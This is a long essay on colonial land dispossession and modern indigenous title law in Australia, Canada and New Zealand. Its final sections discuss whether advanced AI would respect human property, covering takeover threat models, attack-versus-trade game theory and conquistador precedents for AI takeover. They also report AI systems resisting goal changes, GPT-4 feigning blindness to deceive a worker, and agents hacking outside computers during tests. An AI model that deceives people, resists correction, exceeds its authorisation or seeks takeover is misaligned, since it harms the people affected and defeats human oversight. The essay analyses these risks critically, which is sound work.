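Access to a court mattered less by itself. It required money, lawyers and often a journey to London, and the Maasai and Sekgoma lost even after getting a hearing. But without access, no case could reach an independent judge, which is presumably why Canada banned fundraising for Indigenous claims.

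Rivalry between colonial powers helped a people only while it could choose between them. Native nations near the Great Lakes were in a stronger position while Britain might support them, and they lost much of that strength after the War of 1812. In Africa, European rivalry led to treaties that ended Africans' ability to choose between the powers. Support from allies in the colonising country lasted longer, but those allies had their own aims. The merchants who helped to defeat the Lands Bill wanted concessions, and chiefs kept signing them after 1898, sometimes over land that ordinary farmers used.

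Few Europeans settled in West Africa, and land loss in its colonies never reached the scale of Rhodesia or New Zealand. India's princely states also attracted few settlers, and most of the states survived. But even a small number of settlers could bring about dispossession if they wanted land and the government listened to them. Kenya had fewer than 10,000 Europeans in the early 1920s, when its chief justice held, in a dispute over Kikuyu land, that the Kikuyu were now tenants at will of the Crown.

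The need for people's labour could protect their land or lead colonisers to take it. On the Gold Coast, African farmers planted cocoa on land they controlled, and by 1911 the colony was the world's largest exporter. The government collected revenue from the trade and had little reason to replace the growers. The Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled until 1908, had hardly any settlers and depended completely on African labour. It declared "vacant" land its own property and forced people to collect rubber from it. In southern Africa, mine owners and farmers wanted workers who could not support themselves on their own land, and the Cape passed an act in 1894 that limited African landholding partly for that purpose. Landowners were safer where a government depended on their willingness to work and could not easily force them.

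## What has changed in law since courts and the Vatican rejected these doctrines?

Since the 1970s, judges in Canada, Australia and New Zealand have held that indigenous land rights survived colonisation, and have overruled several of the cases that denied this. These judges were independent of the officials who took the land, but their authority came from the states that took it. They have reconsidered who owned colonised land, but not whether the colonising state had acquired the right to govern it.

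### What Mabo rejected and what it kept

The High Court of Australia's decision in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992) changed the law for the whole country, although the dispute concerned only the three Murray Islands, which cover about nine square kilometres. Justice Brennan, who wrote the leading judgment, could have found for the islands' Meriam people on narrow grounds. In the Southern Rhodesia case, Lord Sumner had ranked peoples on a "scale of social organization", and the Meriam, who gardened individual plots, would have ranked fairly high. Brennan instead rejected the scale and overruled the cases that relied on it.

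In Mabo v Queensland (No 2) in 1992, Justice Brennan cited the International Court of Justice's opinion on Western Sahara and refused to keep treating inhabited land as if it had no owners. This also defeated the Crown's claim to have owned all colonial land from the start, because Sir Alfred Stephen had justified that claim in 1847 by saying there was no other proprietor.

Brennan kept the rules that he thought the legal system depended on. He doubted that the Murray Islands could have counted as terra nullius, but held that no Australian court could question how the Crown had acquired sovereignty over them. The Crown kept its radical title, and the titles it had already granted to settlers remained secure.

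The Crown could still extinguish native title. In a nine-point summary of the law, Brennan explained that it did so by granting freehold or a lease, or by using the land for a road, railway or post office. The Meriam lost two acres this way because Queensland had leased the land to a missionary society in 1882.

The government had to show a "clear and plain intention" to extinguish native title, but Crown grants had stronger protection. Courts presume that a statute does not let the Crown take back what it has granted. Brennan held that this presumption did not protect native title, which predated the Crown's rights, because the Crown had never granted it.

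Three of the seven judges thought it was wrongful to extinguish native title by granting someone else conflicting rights to the land, unless a statute clearly authorised this, and that the owners could claim damages. The other four disagreed, except where the Racial Discrimination Act of 1975 provided otherwise. Governments therefore seemed to owe nothing for most of the land they had granted away before 1975.

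To prove native title, a group must show that it has kept its connection with the land under its traditional laws and customs. These may change over time, but once "the tide of history" has washed away any real observance of them, the title ends permanently and the Crown becomes full owner. This rule was hardest on peoples whom settlers had driven off their land early, because they had had the least chance to maintain their connection with it.

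Eddie Mabo did not benefit from the case Australians know by his name. His claim to the land he farmed failed, according to *Eddie Mabo v The State of Queensland* (1993), and he and two of the other four original plaintiffs died before the judgment.

### Native title in Australia since 1992

Parliament passed the Native Title Act in 1993 to set up a process for claims and to validate earlier grants that *Mabo* had put in doubt. In *Wik Peoples v Queensland* (1996), the High Court held by four votes to three that a pastoral lease did not necessarily extinguish native title. Such leases covered about 42 per cent of the country. But where the two sets of rights conflicted, the pastoralist's prevailed. In 1998 Parliament confirmed that many other kinds of lease had extinguished native title and cut back native title holders' right to negotiate over mining.

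Sean Brennan's *Native Title in the Twenty-First Century* (2026) describes a phase of "judicial retrenchment" that began about a decade after *Mabo*. In *Western Australia v Ward*, one of two judgments from 2002 that fit this description, the High Court treated native title as a bundle of separate rights, so a government act could permanently remove some and leave others. It found that the claimants had no native title right to minerals or petroleum.

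In *Yorta Yorta v Victoria*, Australia's High Court rejected a claim to land along the Murray River by five votes to two. The majority required proof that the claimants' society had observed its traditional laws substantially without interruption since Britain acquired sovereignty. The trial judge had ruled against the claimants partly because he read an 1881 petition as evidence that their ancestors had given up their traditional way of life. In the petition, Aboriginal people asked for land to farm because settlers had taken their hunting grounds.

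On 30 July 2026 the Federal Court applied the same test to the Gunditjmara, who claimed rights in the coast around Warrnambool in Victoria. According to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court rejects Gunditjmara native title claim over Victorian coastal area* (2026), they failed to show that they had kept up their laws and customs there. By the end of the case the Gunditjmara accepted that a neighbouring people, the Eastern Maar, were the proper landholders, and asked only for rights to enter the area and use its resources. The Eastern Maar opposed the claim, and the court preferred their evidence. The Gunditjmara still hold native title further west, under settlements reached in 2007 and 2011.

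The High Court of Australia changed the law on compensation in *Commonwealth v Yunupingu* (2025). It held that the constitutional guarantee of just terms covers native title in the Northern Territory, so the Commonwealth may owe compensation for extinguishing it there long before 1975. The case concerned the Gove Peninsula, where the Yolngu had lost Australia's first native title case in 1971. The Gumatj, a Yolngu clan, claimed compensation for land there that the Commonwealth had appropriated or granted to others between 1939 and 1969.

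The decision does much less for Aboriginal people in the states. Allens' *High Court rules on Commonwealth liability for native title acquisitions* (2025) notes that state governments were responsible for most of the extinguishment of native title before 1975, and that their constitutions do not require them to pay just terms. The High Court also left the Federal Court to decide how much the Gumatj should receive. In a 2019 case about the town of Timber Creek, the High Court awarded about A$2.5 million for native title over 1.3 square kilometres. A little over half of that was for the loss of the owners' spiritual connection with their country.

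### How Canada came to protect Aboriginal title

In *Mabo*, Brennan cited Justice Emmett Hall, who had been on the losing side in *Calder v British Columbia* (1973). In that case, the Nisga'a asked the Supreme Court of Canada to declare that they still had title to the Nass valley. Six of the seven judges accepted that such a title had existed, whether or not the Crown had ever recognised it, but they divided three to three on whether it had been extinguished. Hall wrote for the three who thought it had not. The Nisga'a lost because the seventh judge dismissed the case on the ground that they had not obtained the province's permission to sue. The federal government nevertheless began to negotiate land claims that year, and a treaty that took effect in 2000 gave the Nisga'a about 2,000 square kilometres and powers of self-government.

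Since 1982 the Canadian constitution has protected existing Aboriginal and treaty rights. Governments can still infringe these rights if they have a good enough reason, but they can no longer abolish them by ordinary legislation. In Australia, governments can still abolish such rights this way if they pay compensation where the law requires it.

In *Delgamuukw v British Columbia* (1997), Canada's Supreme Court defined Aboriginal title as a collective right to the exclusive use and occupation of land. Its holders can use the land in modern ways, as long as they do not ruin it for later generations, but they can sell it only to the Crown, so pre-emption survives in Canadian law. To prove title, a nation must show that it exclusively occupied the land when Britain asserted sovereignty, which in British Columbia means 1846. It can use oral history as evidence and, unlike an Australian claimant,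 does not have to show that every generation since then has observed its traditional laws. But Chief Justice Antonio Lamer included forestry, mining and "the settlement of foreign populations" among the purposes that might justify infringing the title.

The Supreme Court of Canada first declared Aboriginal title to a particular area in 2014, when it recognised the Tsilhqot'in's title to more than 1,700 square kilometres in the interior of British Columbia. The Tsilhqot'in had moved around their country with the seasons, and the province argued that they could have title only to places they had used intensively, such as villages. The Court disagreed and accepted regular hunting, fishing and trapping as evidence of occupation.

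A dispute over Nootka Island shows how much title to land still depends on what a judge accepts as occupation. The Nuchatlaht, who had fewer than 200 members when they sued in 2017, claimed 201 square kilometres of Crown land. They pointed to 8,386 trees from which people had taken bark or wood, some as early as the sixteenth century. According to Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Nuchatlaht title case heads to Supreme Court of Canada* (2026), the trial judge thought the Nuchatlaht had lived mainly from the sea. He gave them less than 12 square kilometres, none of it above an elevation of 100 metres. In April 2026 British Columbia's Court of Appeal awarded them the whole area, reasoning that they must often have gone above that line for the trees they used. On 15 October the Supreme Court agreed to hear the province's appeal.

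### Two owners of the same land

The Nuchatlaht avoided claiming any land held in fee simple, the fullest form of private ownership, but the Cowichan Tribes claimed some. In August 2025, after a trial of 513 days, Justice Barbara Young of British Columbia's Supreme Court held that they had Aboriginal title to hundreds of acres in Richmond, near Vancouver, where their ancestors had a summer fishing village. The land includes private homes and businesses.

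An Australian court would have rejected the claim to those lots, because in Australia a grant of freehold extinguishes native title. Canadian provinces have had no power to extinguish Aboriginal title since they joined the federation, which British Columbia did in 1871. A provincial grant can therefore give a settler fee simple without extinguishing Aboriginal title to the same land.

Young declared most of Canada's and the City of Richmond's titles in the area invalid. The Cowichan had not asked her to cancel private owners' titles, and she did not, but she described the Cowichan title as the senior interest. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, she reasoned that Aboriginal title can coexist with fee simple because it coexists with Crown title, from which fee simple derives.

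This argument has a weakness. The Crown's underlying title fits alongside Aboriginal title because it does not include a right to live on the land, but fee simple does include that right. Fee simple and Aboriginal title can both exist over the same land, but they cannot both be exercised in full, because a homeowner and the holder of Aboriginal title each have a right to keep the other out.

New Brunswick's Court of Appeal avoided the conflict a few months later, in a case brought by the Wolastoqey Nation against timber companies and others. It held that a court could not declare Aboriginal title over privately owned land, because Aboriginal title and private ownership each carry a right to exclusive use. Justice Ernest Drapeau wrote that such a declaration would "sound the death knell of reconciliation" with other Canadians' interests. The Wolastoqey can still seek a finding that they had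 title, and use it to claim compensation from the Crown. On 28 May 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear their appeal. It gave no reasons, as usual, and the refusal does not mean it agreed with the ruling.

The New Brunswick solution protects people who bought their homes in good faith and makes the government pay for selling land it had not acquired. But the Wolastoqey can never recover the land itself, however strong their claim. In 1833, Marshall protected Juan Percheman's title to land in Florida because a king could not give away what belonged to someone else. Under the New Brunswick rule, the Crown could do so if it paid afterwards.

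Montrose, a Richmond landowner, tried to reopen the Cowichan trial, arguing that nobody had told it its land was at stake. A judge had ruled in 2017 that the Cowichan did not have to formally notify private owners. In June 2026 the court refused Montrose's application as an "abuse of process for relitigation", according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case* (2026). All the parties have appealed the main judgment, including the Cowichan, who want the rest of the land they claimed.

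Carpay reports in *BC should repeal DRIPA and protect homeowners’ property titles* that the appeal court will hear the main arguments in November 2027. He also claims that nobody has sold land in the area since the ruling, and that appraisers value commercial property there at 40 to 70 per cent less than before. Carpay runs a group that campaigns against the decision, and his figures need checking, but uncertainty can lose an owner money even if nobody tries to evict him. HeadTopics' *Cowichan Tribes vs Attorney General Ruling Implications Under New BC Government*, by contrast, reports lawyer James Hickling's view that the claim does not threaten private property, and that several lawyers in the field know of no First Nation that has tried to take a resident's land.

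Negotiators found a better answer in Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off British Columbia's north coast. In 2024 the province recognised Haida title to all of it, about 10,000 square kilometres, and the Haida, from whom the land had been taken, consented to private owners keeping their fee simple titles.

### The UN Declaration and the Vatican's statement

The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples on 13 September 2007 by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it, though all four later endorsed it. The preamble calls doctrines of racial or cultural superiority "legally invalid". Under Article 28, indigenous peoples whose land a state has taken without their free, prior and informed consent should get it back or, where that is not possible, receive fair compensation. But Article 46 rules out using the Declaration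 to break up a sovereign state.

The Declaration is not a treaty and does not bind states by itself, so its force depends mostly on national law. British Columbia passed an act in 2019 requiring the province to align its laws with the Declaration, and in December 2025 the province's Court of Appeal held that the act had immediate legal effect. The Conservative government elected in October 2026 has promised to repeal the act. Repeal would not reverse the Cowichan judgment, as Carpay concedes, because Young relied on the constitution.

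Indigenous groups had asked the Vatican for decades to revoke the fifteenth-century papal bulls. On 30 March 2023, two Vatican departments jointly stated that the doctrine of discovery "is not part of the teaching of the Catholic Church". They conceded that the bulls had not adequately reflected the equal dignity and rights of indigenous peoples, and repudiated any ideas that denied those rights, including the "legal and political" doctrine of discovery. They said colonial powers had manipulated the bulls for political purposes to justify immoral acts.

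Critics objected that the statement repudiates the doctrine without formally revoking the bulls. The Vatican held, as it had told the UN in 2010, that later events and papal documents had already cancelled *Inter caetera*. This is legally reasonable, since the bulls have no legal force and no court in the United States, Canada or Australia bases a land title on them.

The critics have a stronger point about history. *Dum Diversas*, issued by Nicholas V, authorised the king of Portugal to reduce pagans to perpetual slavery, so the king did not need to manipulate it to justify enslaving them. By blaming the colonial powers, the Vatican understated what its own popes had written. Formal revocation would have made this understatement harder, although it would not have returned any land.

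### New Zealand's foreshore

New Zealand's Parliament has twice changed the law after courts took a more generous view of Māori rights to the coast. In *Ngāti Apa v Attorney-General* (2003), tribes from the top of the South Island, frustrated at failing to get permits for marine farms, had asked the Māori Land Court to investigate their claim to the foreshore and seabed. The Court of Appeal unanimously held that the Land Court could do so, since customary title might have survived there, and rejected Prendergast's reasoning in *Wi Parata*.

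The decision gave the tribes only the right to have their claim heard, but many other New Zealanders feared losing access to beaches. In 2004, before the claim could be heard, Parliament gave the Crown ownership of the foreshore and seabed, except for the parts that were already privately owned. Thousands marched on Parliament in protest, and a minister, Tariana Turia, resigned and helped found the Māori Party.

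That party later supported a National government, which replaced the act in 2011. Under the new act, nobody owns the foreshore. Māori groups can win "customary marine title", which lets them refuse permission for some developments but not sell the land or keep the public out. To win it, a group must show that it has held the area under Māori custom and has exclusively used and occupied it since 1840 without substantial interruption.

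In 2023 the Court of Appeal interpreted this test generously, and the government proposed to override the ruling with legislation. The Supreme Court overturned much of that interpretation in December 2024, but Parliament still tightened the test in October 2025. Applicants can no longer prove exclusive use by spiritual or cultural association without physical activity. The amendment also cancelled awards that courts had made since July 2024, so groups that had already won had to return to court.

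### How much has moved

Australian courts have recognised native title over roughly 40 per cent of the country, far more than expected in 1992. But in most of that area the owners cannot exclude others, and they share the land with pastoralists and miners. Much of the land is desert or remote grazing country.

In Canada, Indigenous peoples have gained very little land through contested court cases. Even if the Nuchatlaht and the Cowichan win their appeals, judges will have declared Aboriginal title after a trial over about 0.2 per cent of British Columbia. Governments have transferred much more land by agreement. Under a 1993 settlement, the Inuit of Nunavut received about 350,000 square kilometres and more than C$1.1 billion, in a region where hardly anyone else lived. But the Nisga'a would probably not have got a treaty if *Calder* had gone clearly against them, and the risk of losing in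 court is still a government's best reason to negotiate.

New Zealand has mostly settled claims with money. In 1998 Ngāi Tahu received a settlement worth NZ$170 million for their losses in the South Island. The United States has recognised claims too, but since *Sherrill* its courts have dismissed some of the largest as too old.

Indigenous peoples have recovered the most land where few settlers wanted it, which is also where colonial law protected them best. Where cities and farms cover the land, governments usually offer money instead, and judges look for ways to leave the present owners in place.

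### Why the judges leave sovereignty alone

None of these courts has held that the state lacked sovereignty over indigenous land. In its 2014 judgment for the Tsilhqot'in, the Supreme Court of Canada wrote that terra nullius had never applied in Canada, but also that the Crown acquired radical title to all of British Columbia when it asserted sovereignty.

John Borrows finds these two statements hard to reconcile. Britain had not conquered the Tsilhqot'in, and they had signed no treaty. If their land was not ownerless either, it is unclear how Britain could have gained any title to it by declaration. Borrows argues that the Court rejected terra nullius in name but kept its main result.

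Judges have a practical reason for not answering him. A Canadian court gets its authority from the Canadian state, so a ruling that the state had never lawfully acquired British Columbia would undermine the court's own authority. The court also could not enforce such a ruling against the government. In *Johnson*, Marshall had made much the same point about a conqueror's courts. An international court would not have this difficulty, but only states can sue there.

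This explains why a national court cannot abolish the state's sovereignty, but not why it must treat that sovereignty as complete. American courts have accepted since *Worcester* that tribes keep some power to govern themselves, although Congress can limit it. Australia's High Court has refused to recognise any surviving Aboriginal sovereignty. Canadian courts have been less definite. In 2004 the Supreme Court of Canada described treaties as a way to reconcile earlier Aboriginal sovereignty with "assumed Crown sovereignty", and in 2024 it upheld a federal act affirming Indigenous peoples' authority over child and family services.

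## Would AI systems have their own reasons to respect human property?

Colonial governments tended to respect indigenous property when they needed the owners' work, feared a rival or answered to an independent court. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked what would stop AI systems from taking human property if they became more capable than people and did most of the world's work. Humans might then still own land, shares and buildings but have little power to defend them. Robin Hanson, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, and Guive Assadi each argue that AI systems could have selfish reasons to respect this property, even if they cared nothing for its owners.

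### Retiring among robots

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson, an economist, compares living among robots to choosing a country to retire in. He points out that retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly care whether the locals obey the law and respect property. He argues that if robots keep the peace with humans using the same law they use among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings in a much richer world.

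Hanson therefore thinks good law matters more than giving AI systems the right values. The philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal in which people could prove that an AI system, and any system it created, would always have certain benign values. Hanson replies in *Chalmers Reply #2* that it would be easier and safer to enforce contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to keep particular loyalties. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* objects that an AI system that wanted people to get what they want would in principle be far better for them than one that merely traded with them. Hanson could accept this and still prefer law, because he doubts that anyone can guarantee an AI system's values.

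His argument depends on AI systems applying the same law to people as to one another. French citizens in Algeria lived under ordinary law while their government applied the indigénat to Muslims. AI systems might likewise need courts and contracts to deal with one another but not with people.

At first glance, according to *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, anyone with the power to take a human's property would do so if, after subtracting the cost of stealing it, the property was worth more than whatever the human might produce with it. An idle owner produces nothing, so by this reasoning only the cost of stealing protects him.

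### Making trade pay better than war

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to argue that AI systems could have more to gain from trading with humans than from attacking them. They consider systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from their owners'. An AI company can switch off or retrain such a system, which gives the system a reason to disable humans first. Each side can attack, meaning that it tries to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other. Salib and Goldstein assign these payoffs:

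| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI systems ignore** | AI systems 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore them, the AI systems get 5,000 by attacking instead of 3,000. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each by ignoring each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

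Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening to punish an AI system would not help, because it already expects humans to switch it off. Humans could instead promise to make it work for them without deleting it. This would keep the peace only if the AI systems' payoff were more than 1,000 and the humans' more than 3,000. Together those exceed 4,000, which is possible if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000 but not if it is worth 3,999. Humans would also be tempted to break the promise, since keeping it would leave them worse off. A contract not to attack would be no better, because after a breach there might be no court left to hear the claim.

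Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. An AI system might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. In their model, each completed trade gives each side a payoff of only 3, but the two sides can keep trading, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

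This makes peace possible but not certain. A side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing, so a side that expects an attack should still attack. The model also ignores the fact that people usually value later gains less. Salib and Goldstein write that allowing for this would generally just mean more trades, but that is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3,000.

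Salib and Goldstein call their numbers schematic, so their argument depends on how much trade with humans would really be worth. Humans could sell resources to AI systems, but once those were sold, they would have to sell their work. Salib and Goldstein argue that this work could stay valuable even if AI systems did every job better. They imagine a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because her half-hour is worth $500. An AI system short of computer chips might similarly pay people to maintain its servers, since people do not need chips to live. People do need energy, however, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI system short of energy would do better to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

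Research on human conflicts mostly links trade with peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other, for instance, have less religious conflict today. But needing people's labour is not always a reason to respect their property, as the Congo Free State showed.

### Fear of being next

*The case for AI property rights* is by Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. His argument does not assume that anyone will need human workers. He asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska's property, which he values at about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a civil war. He thinks they refrain partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they own have little reason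 to work or invest.

Guive Assadi's main historical example is Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops from peasants between 1918 and 1921. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation cannot explain the whole collapse.

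Assadi would give AI systems with lasting goals the right to earn wages, refuse work and own property. These systems would then have savings to lose if property became insecure. Developers would also have to train systems willing to repay the cost of creating them, which he thinks would encourage developers to make AI systems that share human goals.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, doubted this last point. A developer that could make its systems hand over their wages could presumably make them do anything else it wanted, so it would hardly need to give them property to keep people safe. Assadi agreed that the proposal would have little point if developers could keep this control forever. But he expects the values of AI systems to drift over many generations, and thinks property rights would protect people once that had happened.

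### What a seizure would cost

Assadi does not put numbers on the fear of being next, but a simple example shows how large its effect must be for his argument to hold. Suppose the world's wealth is 100, of which humans own 10 and AI systems 90. If the AI systems seize the human share and nothing else changes, they have 100. If frightened owners then invest less and total wealth falls by 15 per cent, the AI systems have 85, five less than they started with. The seizure leaves them richer only if total wealth falls by less than 10 per cent.

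If humans owned only 2 of the 100, a loss of just over 2 per cent would make the seizure a mistake. In this respect people would be safer as their share shrank, because there would be less to take. But AI owners might also be less alarmed if so small a share were seized from humans.

The result changes if AI owners believe that only humans can lose their property in this way, because nobody else then has a reason to stop investing. If carrying out the seizure costs 1, the AI systems finish with 99 instead of 90.

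Their beliefs might lie between these extremes. Suppose that total wealth would fall by 80 per cent if every AI owner were certain of being next, and by proportionately less if they thought it less likely. Wealth would then fall by 10 per cent if they put the chance of being next at one in eight. If they put it at one in twenty, wealth would fall by only 4 per cent and the seizure would be profitable.

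These calculations also treat AI systems as a single owner. Suppose a group of them holding 30 takes the whole human share, and total wealth then falls by 20 per cent. The group's wealth rises from 30 to 32, while the other AI systems' wealth falls from 60 to 48. The others would have good reason to prevent this, and Assadi suggests that AI systems might police one another. Filan worried that if each system had even a small chance of starting a seizure, one eventually would, and the rest would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this possibility "somewhat concerning".

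### Who would feel threatened?

Filan's main objection was that AI systems could easily tell useful parties from useless ones. They could take property from humans, who would be producing nothing, and spare every AI system that still did useful work, so none of those systems would need to feel threatened.

Assadi replied that a system that is useful today will one day be obsolete and living on its savings, as humans are, and will then regret having helped to establish that useless owners can lose everything. Assadi anticipated the objection that developers might keep upgrading AI systems so that they never became obsolete, and asked why developers could not upgrade people too. Filan thought upgrading people would be harder, because developers can design AI systems from the start to be upgraded.

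Even AI systems that had no fear for themselves might depend on others that did. Filan imagined the most capable systems doing 60 per cent of the work, weaker ones doing 40 per cent and humans doing none. Assadi thought that if the strongest took the humans' property, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages. Filan replied that the strongest could also seize the weaker systems' computers and run copies of themselves on them, which no human conqueror could do with captured land. Assadi answered that computers are easier to destroy than land, so the weaker systems could threaten to destroy their own computers. He added that some simple jobs might always suit small systems, so the strongest would have to build such systems again.

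These replies work if an AI owner thinks of itself as a future retiree, but not if it thinks of itself mainly as an AI. Settlers in New South Wales bought and improved land that the government had taken from Aboriginal people. They seem to have had little fear of losing it in the same way, because they could see that the government treated settlers differently.

Another reason Assadi wants AI systems to have rights is that he recognises the danger of a division between them and humans. If the law denied them rights, they would have an obvious reason to unite against people. He expects that if humans and many kinds of AI system owned property and worked in the same organisations, they would form alliances that included both. This is plausible while people still take part in the work, but it is less clear what would hold these alliances together once people stopped.

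### Better coordination

Assadi accepts that AI systems will probably cooperate better than people. If they could cooperate perfectly, they could divide up human property by agreement and would not need secure ownership to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi doubts they will cooperate that well, because even rational parties may fail to reach a deal if they cannot prove what they know or commit themselves to future actions. Two AI systems could show each other their code, but nobody can read a neural network's intentions from its code. They could jointly build a third system to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in it.

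He also denies that a gap in sophistication leads to theft. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, and it does not take his stock. But both are subject to courts that Amazon does not control. The comparison shows that the weak can be safe where a third party enforces the law, and most colonised peoples lacked that protection.

Filan thought that humans might be to AI systems as animals are to humans. Assadi answered with the researcher Katja Grace's argument that people do not trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer. If ants could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Filan replied that AI systems might invent forms of cooperation that humans could not understand either. He also observed that the possibility of AI systems later following their example does not stop people from killing pigs.

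Assadi answered that pigs do not observe any rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about how future AI systems might treat them. But Filan's impression was that even most people who work on the risks of AI are not vegetarian. Assadi, a former vegetarian, said that he might have to reconsider. This is a small but real example of people who can imagine being treated as pigs are and mostly carry on as before.

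### A single ruler or a hostile majority

Assadi concedes that his argument fails if one AI system can meet all its own needs. Such a system would have no trading partners to frighten and no stronger successor to fear unless it built one. Salib and Goldstein's argument has the same limit, and they leave aside systems that could reliably overpower humanity. They would also deny AI systems any right to copy or improve themselves freely, since either could suddenly shift the balance of power.

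A system could gain this kind of lead if AI software improved itself faster and faster. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, progress accelerates if software efficiency more than doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, and fizzles out if it less than doubles. Assadi thinks recent AI research is about as likely to be above this threshold as below it. But researchers have also had growing supplies of chips and data, which would not increase fast enough during a sudden acceleration. In January 2026 he put the chance of such an acceleration at 5 to 10 per cent.

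When Filan asked about the risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar, Assadi hesitantly guessed that it was 5 to 10 per cent if AI systems had property rights and perhaps twice that if they did not. He attributed much of the remaining risk to a single system, or a well-coordinated society of systems, rapidly outgrowing the rest of the economy.

AI systems that held most of the wealth and political power might not need to seize human property, because they could change the law or tax people heavily. Salib and Goldstein consider the opposite danger, that humans might tax AI systems until the systems' rights were worthless. They note that governments rarely do this to foreign companies or immigrants, even though neither can usually vote, because it would destroy the gains from dealing with them. That reason protects people who produce something, but taxing idle owners might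 do little harm to the economy.

Assadi's argument is also weaker against a tax than against a seizure. A tax of 5 per cent a year on human wealth would raise only 0.5 of the 100 in its first year, so even a small loss of confidence would outweigh the revenue. But a predictable tax that applied only to humans might cause hardly any alarm, and at that rate people whose savings earned nothing would lose more than half of them in fourteen years. Assadi argues mainly against taking everything. He accepts that taking part of a weaker group's property can be economically rational, and he expects some people to lose theirs in future wars and revolutions.

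### Do present systems keep to rules?

No AI system owns property yet, so nobody can observe whether ownership would make one respect other owners. It is easier to see how present systems treat the limits people set for them. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which AI systems resisted attempts to change their goals. In another test, OpenAI's GPT-4 had to hire a worker online to solve a puzzle designed to keep software out of websites. GPT-4 pretended to be blind when the worker asked why it needed help.

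Developers reported more serious incidents in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computers without authorisation during security tests. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated one of these incidents and confirmed that large numbers of agents had worked together on the attack.

These reports fit badly with Assadi's remark to Filan that "alignment is working, basically". They do not refute his argument about property, because the agents had no savings to protect, and he would not give property rights to the systems that existed when he spoke. They are a more direct problem for Hanson, whose argument that people can safely retire among AI systems requires those systems to obey the law. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer during a test is probably not considering how this affects anyone's confidence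 in property. Assadi's argument, like Salib and Goldstein's, depends on systems that think much further ahead.

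## Could humans lose their property under AI-run law without any law being broken?

AI systems that seized human property by force would break the law, but colonial governments took much of their land under statutes, treaties and judgments that their own courts upheld. Writers who compare AI with colonialism have mostly discussed the danger of sudden conquest rather than legal dispossession.

### Conquest as a precedent

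*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, argues against the view that an AI system could take over only if it was more powerful than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler with fewer than 200 men, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with small fleets. The conquistadors were much weaker than the empires they attacked, and they relied on local allies. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. After reading more history, he said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion had not changed.

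Assadi answers that conquerors seldom took everything. Some Aztec royals became Spanish nobles, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its lands. The Mongols planned to kill the people of China and turn their fields into pasture, but their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. The royal house of Hyderabad kept its lands until 1948, after the British had left India.

These claims are mostly right. Cortés gave Moctezuma's daughter Isabel the tribute of Tacuba, near Mexico City, though he had hanged her husband, the last Aztec ruler. Tlaxcala had fought on Cortés's side. Hyderabad's ruler lost his state when India's army took it but kept a large private fortune, so he is an even better example of secure property than Assadi suggests.

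But Kokotajlo mainly discusses sovereignty and Assadi mainly discusses property, so both can be right about Mexico. Keeping one's property after losing sovereignty is limited comfort, because the new sovereign can change property law later.

The conquerors also had reasons for restraint that might not apply to AI systems. Assadi told AXRP that the Spanish kept Aztec royals as nobles "just to make it easier to run the place", and the Mongols wanted the farmers' taxes. In the future he describes, AI systems would not need humans as administrators or taxpayers.

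### The Cherokee and the Tasmanians

Assadi accepts that the United States took more than most conquerors but argues that it acted against its own interests. In his account, Jefferson's policy was working. The Cherokee were adopting modern farming, which would require perhaps a tenth of their land, and the government could have taken the rest without harming them. He blames their removal on Jackson's racism and on the government's inability to keep settlers out. He thinks the removal badly hurt the country because other tribes stopped trusting American promises.

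Removal was expensive. The war to drive the Seminole from Florida, which began in December 1835, cost at least $30 million and killed about 1,500 soldiers. The evidence for a loss of trust is weaker. Native nations further west went on signing treaties until 1871, though Spirling found that the terms became harsher, and white landowners do not seem to have worried that their own land would be taken next. Removal could also benefit the people who pushed for it even if it was bad for the country, since Georgians won Cherokee land in a lottery while federal taxpayers paid for the army.

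Jefferson's plan had also run into trouble before Jackson took office, because the Cherokee became successful farmers and then refused to sell.

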